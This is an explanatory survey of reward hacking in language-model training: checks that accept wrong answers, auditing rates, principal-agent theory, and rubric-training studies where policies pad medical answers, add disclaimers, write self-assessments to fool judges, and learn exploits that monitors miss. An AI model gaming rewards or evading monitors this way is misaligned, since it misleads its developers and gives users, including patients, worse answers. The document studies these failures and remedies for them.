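Moya and colleagues tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy makes one choice in each situation and gets a reward. When 10% of the passing answers were errors at the start, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout training. In a separate test with a neural network policy, projected correction reduced errors and increased correct answers, while direct correction at first reduced both.

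They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check examined only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed, but 2.2% were correct. With projected correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor graded every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it graded a quarter of them.

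This is a large improvement, but the task suits the method because every prompt contained the same obvious trick, so almost any error the auditor found showed what to correct. A policy that writes essays may have dozens of unrelated bad habits, some of them rare.

### How many audits, and who can do them

Detecting that a check has gone wrong takes few audits. If a share $q$ of accepted answers are errors, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random audits is

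$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Auditing 59 accepted answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 5% of all accepted answers are errors. If 1% are, it takes 299 audits. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many answers the policy writes. In the earlier example, the share of errors among accepted answers rose from 30% to 72%. Auditing 100 accepted answers before the rise and 100 after would easily reveal it.

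Correcting the policy takes more auditing, because the auditor has to keep finding errors as the policy changes. If each step has 256 answers and 8% of them are accepted errors, that is about 20 errors per step. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers finds about five of them. Auditing 1% finds none in roughly four steps out of five, and any error found counts 100 times, so most steps get no correction and the rest get a very large one.

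Auditors can use their time better by auditing suspicious answers more often. The estimate stays correct on average as long as every accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. A judge could therefore help choose what to audit without deciding the result, much as the critic trained by Wu and colleagues picks a doubtful claim for an external check.

For the digit task, a program that has the full answer could be the auditor. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist could decide whether an answer is safe to give to a patient. Essays are harder to audit because two competent readers may disagree without either being simply wrong. Auditors can still agree in advance to judge narrower questions, such as whether an essay supports its main claim, but the correction covers only those questions.

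Whether a model has cheated can depend on how a test's terms are defined. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model, playing chess in a test of "your ability", used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When a file defined ability as relying on one's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. An auditor grading the original games would first have had to decide whether using an available tool broke the rules.

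A stronger language model would be a cheaper auditor, but the theory assumes that audit verdicts are correct, and a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the exploits an automated monitor detects can teach a policy to use those the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the policy learns from detected exploits to a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some exploits that the monitors had missed.

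Human auditors make mistakes too, and auditing a larger sample averages out only the random ones. If the pharmacist doesn't notice that an answer omits the signs of bleeding, projected correction treats that answer as correct, even when the pharmacist audits every answer the policy writes.

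## When every check passes and quality still falls

Now suppose the pharmacist never makes a mistake, but developers only ask whether each answer about warfarin is safe. The audit will catch every unsafe answer, but it will also approve a safe, accurate answer that is so long the patient stops reading before the signs of bleeding. The problem is coverage, or how much of what matters in an answer the checks and criteria examine. The policy that answered "config" to satisfy a limit on repeated words exploited a similar gap. Accurate checks can even do harm if training improves the qualities they examine at the expense of the others.

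### Paying for part of a job

Economists found the same problem in performance pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

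Who is right depends on how the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's effort. If the tests measure basic skills exactly and nothing measures the rest, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured teaching. $k$ is the amount of unmeasured teaching lost for each extra unit of basic skills. If $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 1.5 and $k$ is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.25. If $k$ is 1 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so any bonus does harm, even though the tests measure something valuable without error. If teaching grammar makes it easier to teach essay writing, $k$ is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of the grammar alone.

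In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without some care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. They assume that the builder does a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, and that effort spent on speed leaves less for care.

A language model's answers have limited room, even though the model doesn't get tired. In a 300-word answer, using 60 words for one more side effect leaves 60 fewer for everything else. Without a word limit, the reader's attention is still limited. The starting policy also resembles the builder on a fixed wage, since it writes passable answers before anyone rewards it. Nobody knows the sign of $k$ in advance, that is, whether rewarding the checkable qualities will crowd out the others or improve them too.

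### Ten units of effort

Suppose a policy divides ten units of effort between a quality that a check examines, $a$, and one that no check examines, $b$. The value of an answer is

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

so each quality matters most when it is scarce.

| Effort on the checked quality | Effort on the unchecked quality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
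| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Rewarding only the checked quality shifts all ten units to it and lowers the value from 4.47 to 3.16. Moving the first unit lowers the value by 0.02 and moving the last lowers it by 0.84, so the damage is easy to miss early in training.

A small reward for the second quality helps only a little. If the reward is $0.9\sqrt{a} + 0.1\sqrt{b}$, the policy maximizes it by putting 9.88 units into the first quality and 0.12 into the second. The resulting value is 3.49, which recovers only a quarter of the loss. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the split is 9 to 1 and the value is 4.00.

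Training on one quality can still be better than no training, because it may increase the total effort. A starting policy that puts 2.5 units into each quality also achieves 3.16. Training that puts all the effort into one quality therefore has to double the total to break even, and a smaller increase makes the answers worse.

### When the damage has no limit

The loss in this example stops at 3.16 because the second quality can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such a loss would keep growing. In their model, a person values all $L$ attributes of the world, but a robot maximises a proxy based on only some of them. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states $s$ are possible, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum.

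That may not be a disaster. The main theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to the person:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is closed and bounded for every level of utility $u$. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. Then optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given $u$, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't closed and bounded for every $u$, optimising some incomplete proxies doesn't have this effect.

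The condition holds if three things are true. First, each attribute's sensitivity (the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses) never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to zero. Second, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, increasing any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

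The square-root example has all three properties, but its unchecked quality can't get worse without limit. Real answers also have a worst case, so unlimited loss is an idealisation. The theorem is still a reason to ask how bad an omitted quality could become. Clumsy wording does fairly little harm even at its worst, but a policy that isn't rewarded for accuracy can make false claims about drug doses.

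### A better judge and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in rubric training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the trained model's answers every 25 steps. The table shows the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

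| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Late in training, most of the new credit the policy learned to get from the weaker judge was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316.

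The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the answer only implied something it had to state, or left out a required reason or qualification. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the right point.

If a judge's errors were the whole problem, the policy with the stronger judge should have written better answers than the starting model. The panel compared the two on 500 medical prompts. When its members graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

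| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

By these ratings, the fixed wage would have been the better contract. The overall rating fell less under the stronger judge, by about 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weaker one.

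### What the rubrics rewarded

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

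Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements, which require knowledge, improved by only 12.5 percentage points. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

For a given prompt, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. When they tested the same policy on HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults, but the policy never trained on those criteria, so their balance can't explain the smaller decline.

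The ratings without a rubric also come from language models, and their instructions favoured the starting model's style. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but patients or doctors might weigh completeness differently, and none were consulted. Each setting had only one training run.

Other judges can disagree sharply when they have no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges compared a rubric-trained science policy with its starting model. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model in 90.3% of comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%. In medicine, both judges preferred the starting model, GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7%, which supports the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues in that field.

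### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation for the decline. When a reward adds up separate criteria, a policy can make up for a missed decision with easier points. An answer about warfarin could omit the signs of bleeding and recover the lost points by mentioning ice, rest and a healthy diet. The researchers made small edits to the starting model's answers in 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

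They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with the same criteria combined in different ways. They had a language model grade its answers using HealthBench's usual criteria and a separate set from practising clinicians, which covers whether an answer gets the key decision right and states it clearly.

| Reward | Usual criteria | Key decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
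| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing only how the reward combined the criteria recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss on key decisions. Halving the length limit recovered almost none, so length was more a symptom than the cause. Even with the best of these rewards, the policy still performed well below the starting model. The remaining gap may come partly from what the criteria omit and partly from the reward still adding up the group scores.

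Training the same model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised its score on key decisions to 66.3. The model also did at least as well on the usual criteria as any policy trained with a reward, although its medical exam score fell from 65.2 to 59.5. The prompts and rubrics were therefore not harmful in themselves.

The effect also varied by field. In similar tests of whether answers suited the request, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and general writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, $k$ seems to be positive for medical advice and negative for writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

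A quality can decline even when the rubric includes it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), the total score for chat answers rose during training while the score on criteria that explicitly asked for conciseness fell steadily. Those criteria had little weight, so the policy gained more by adding material than it lost by being long-winded.

One remedy normalises the scores for each group of criteria separately across the answers to a prompt, then gives every group equal influence. Late in training, the average score on Arena-Hard was 72.5 with this method, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum. Averaging the groups without normalising them gave 64.8, because the groups whose scores varied most then dominated. At the end of training, answers were 13% shorter than with the ordinary sum, but they were still getting longer. This method protects only the qualities that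 the rubric mentions.

To reach the missing qualities, Xia and colleagues add a reward model trained on general preferences. They first subtract the part of its score that the rubric can predict:

$$\tilde{A}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{A_{\text{pref}} - \sum_d \beta_d A_d}{\tau}$$

$A_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward model's normalised score, and $A_d$ is the normalised score for rubric group $d$. The coefficients $\beta_d$ measure the overlap between them, and $\tau$ rescales what is left. The Arena-Hard average rose to 79.6, compared with 78.1 for simply adding the two rewards and 77.1 for the reward model alone. The method widens coverage, but the extra coverage comes from a reward model whose standards nobody can read. The part of its score that the rubric can't predict may reward padding as well as relevance. Arena-Hard wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference, since a language model grades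 it.

### Penalising faults

Adding criteria for things an answer should avoid is a more readable way to widen coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who found that policies wrote long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge, and who proposed criteria against this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ends each group of criteria with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the group. Before training, adding an unnecessary and risky medical test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points.

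The effect on trained policies was much smaller. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score on key decisions from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs. One reason may be that people can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers more of these, but the judge then has to find the errors itself.

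The weight given to each criterion also matters. In the ten-unit example, giving the second quality a tenth of the weight recovered only a quarter of the loss. The conciseness criteria that Xia and colleagues tracked show the same weakness in practice. A penalty extends coverage to faults that someone has anticipated, if it is large enough to outweigh what the policy gains from them.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

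Developers can also update a rubric as the policy changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy can guarantee improvement, but only under demanding conditions. At each update, the person must reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity then. The robot must waste no resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one, and it must move slowly enough for the next update to arrive in time. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

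In the ten-unit example, suppose the policy has reached a division of 8 to 2. An extra unit of the second quality is then worth about twice as much as an extra unit of the first. Rewarding only the second quality moves effort back towards 5 and 5, where the value reaches 4.47, up from 4.24. At that point the person has to stop or switch again, because continuing would shift too much effort to the second quality, just as too much had gone to the first.

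When every check passes and quality still falls, it is hard to tell which aspect of quality has declined. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric's criteria and weights during training in response to the policy's errors, but keeps the original rubric's intended requirements. This should make those requirements harder to satisfy with a trick, but it does little to cover a quality the rubric's writers never considered, such as conciseness. In one of its tests, three stronger judges use rubrics to score responses to separate prompts. Like the rubric-based comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, this test can show that a policy has fooled its judge, but not that the rubric omits something.

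*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. This keeps the criteria fixed during training, but it can't address habits the policy develops later. When rubrics do change along with the policy, Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and of criteria that drift from their original purpose. For example, a policy that writes long answers could lead a model to write criteria that only long answers can meet.

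### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric as it is but removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. It removes the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the answers' scores remain comparable. The aim is to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion every time, such as opening with a tidy summary to seem well organised.

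GPT-4o-mini judged the policies' answers during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to new prompts, using new rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
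| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best scores in medicine and raised them slightly in science. Its main effect was to reduce the decline after the peak. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse.

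The mathematics suggests why dropout can't widen coverage. An answer's lead over its group, $L$, is the sum of a contribution $x_k$ from each criterion $k$, which is the criterion's weight times the amount by which the answer beats the group's average on it. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of dropping out, the average and variance of the remaining lead, $L'$, are

$$\text{average of } L' = (1-f)\,L, \qquad \text{variance of } L' = f(1-f)\sum_k x_k^2$$

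Group normalisation removes the factor $1-f$, so on average training pushes the policy in roughly the same direction as before. A quality the rubric omits has no weight in any selection.

Dropping criteria changes how noisy the reward is. An answer that leads only because of its tidy summary loses that lead whenever the criterion rewarding the summary is dropped, while an answer that leads on ten criteria usually keeps most of its lead. Relying on a tidy summary therefore earns a less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition that their experiments don't prove.

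Dropping too many criteria reduces coverage further. With 60% of them gone, the late score in medicine was 27.7, slightly worse than without dropout. The researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer represented every aspect of quality.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria check the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. Doing so improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two fields and three model sizes.

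### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, developers can stop training near the peak. Stopping early limits how far the policy moves towards what the rubric rewards, but it doesn't extend what the checks cover. The peak is hard to find because the training reward usually keeps rising even after quality starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They give the current policy the rubric as part of its instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the same policy would find those answers if it had only the prompt:

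$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\bigr]$$

Here $o$ is an answer, and each $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, given either the prompt alone or both the prompt and the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's rubric score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weaker judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero would therefore have avoided the late decline in the panel's score.

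Tracking the gap wouldn't have helped with the stronger judge. The gap kept closing until the end of those runs, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet those runs produced the medical policy whose answers the panel, judging without a rubric, liked less than the starting model's. The gap measures how well a policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect damage to anything the rubric leaves out.

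Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, holding the omitted qualities fixed while the others improve would prevent the damage. But the usual penalty, on KL divergence, restrains wanted and unwanted changes alike. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored the score on key decisions only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

People comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's, without a rubric, would provide a better stopping signal. They would be too slow and expensive to score every answer in training, but a stopping rule needs only a small sample at intervals. The comparisons would have to begin early, because in repeated medical runs with a weighted sum, the score on key decisions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.
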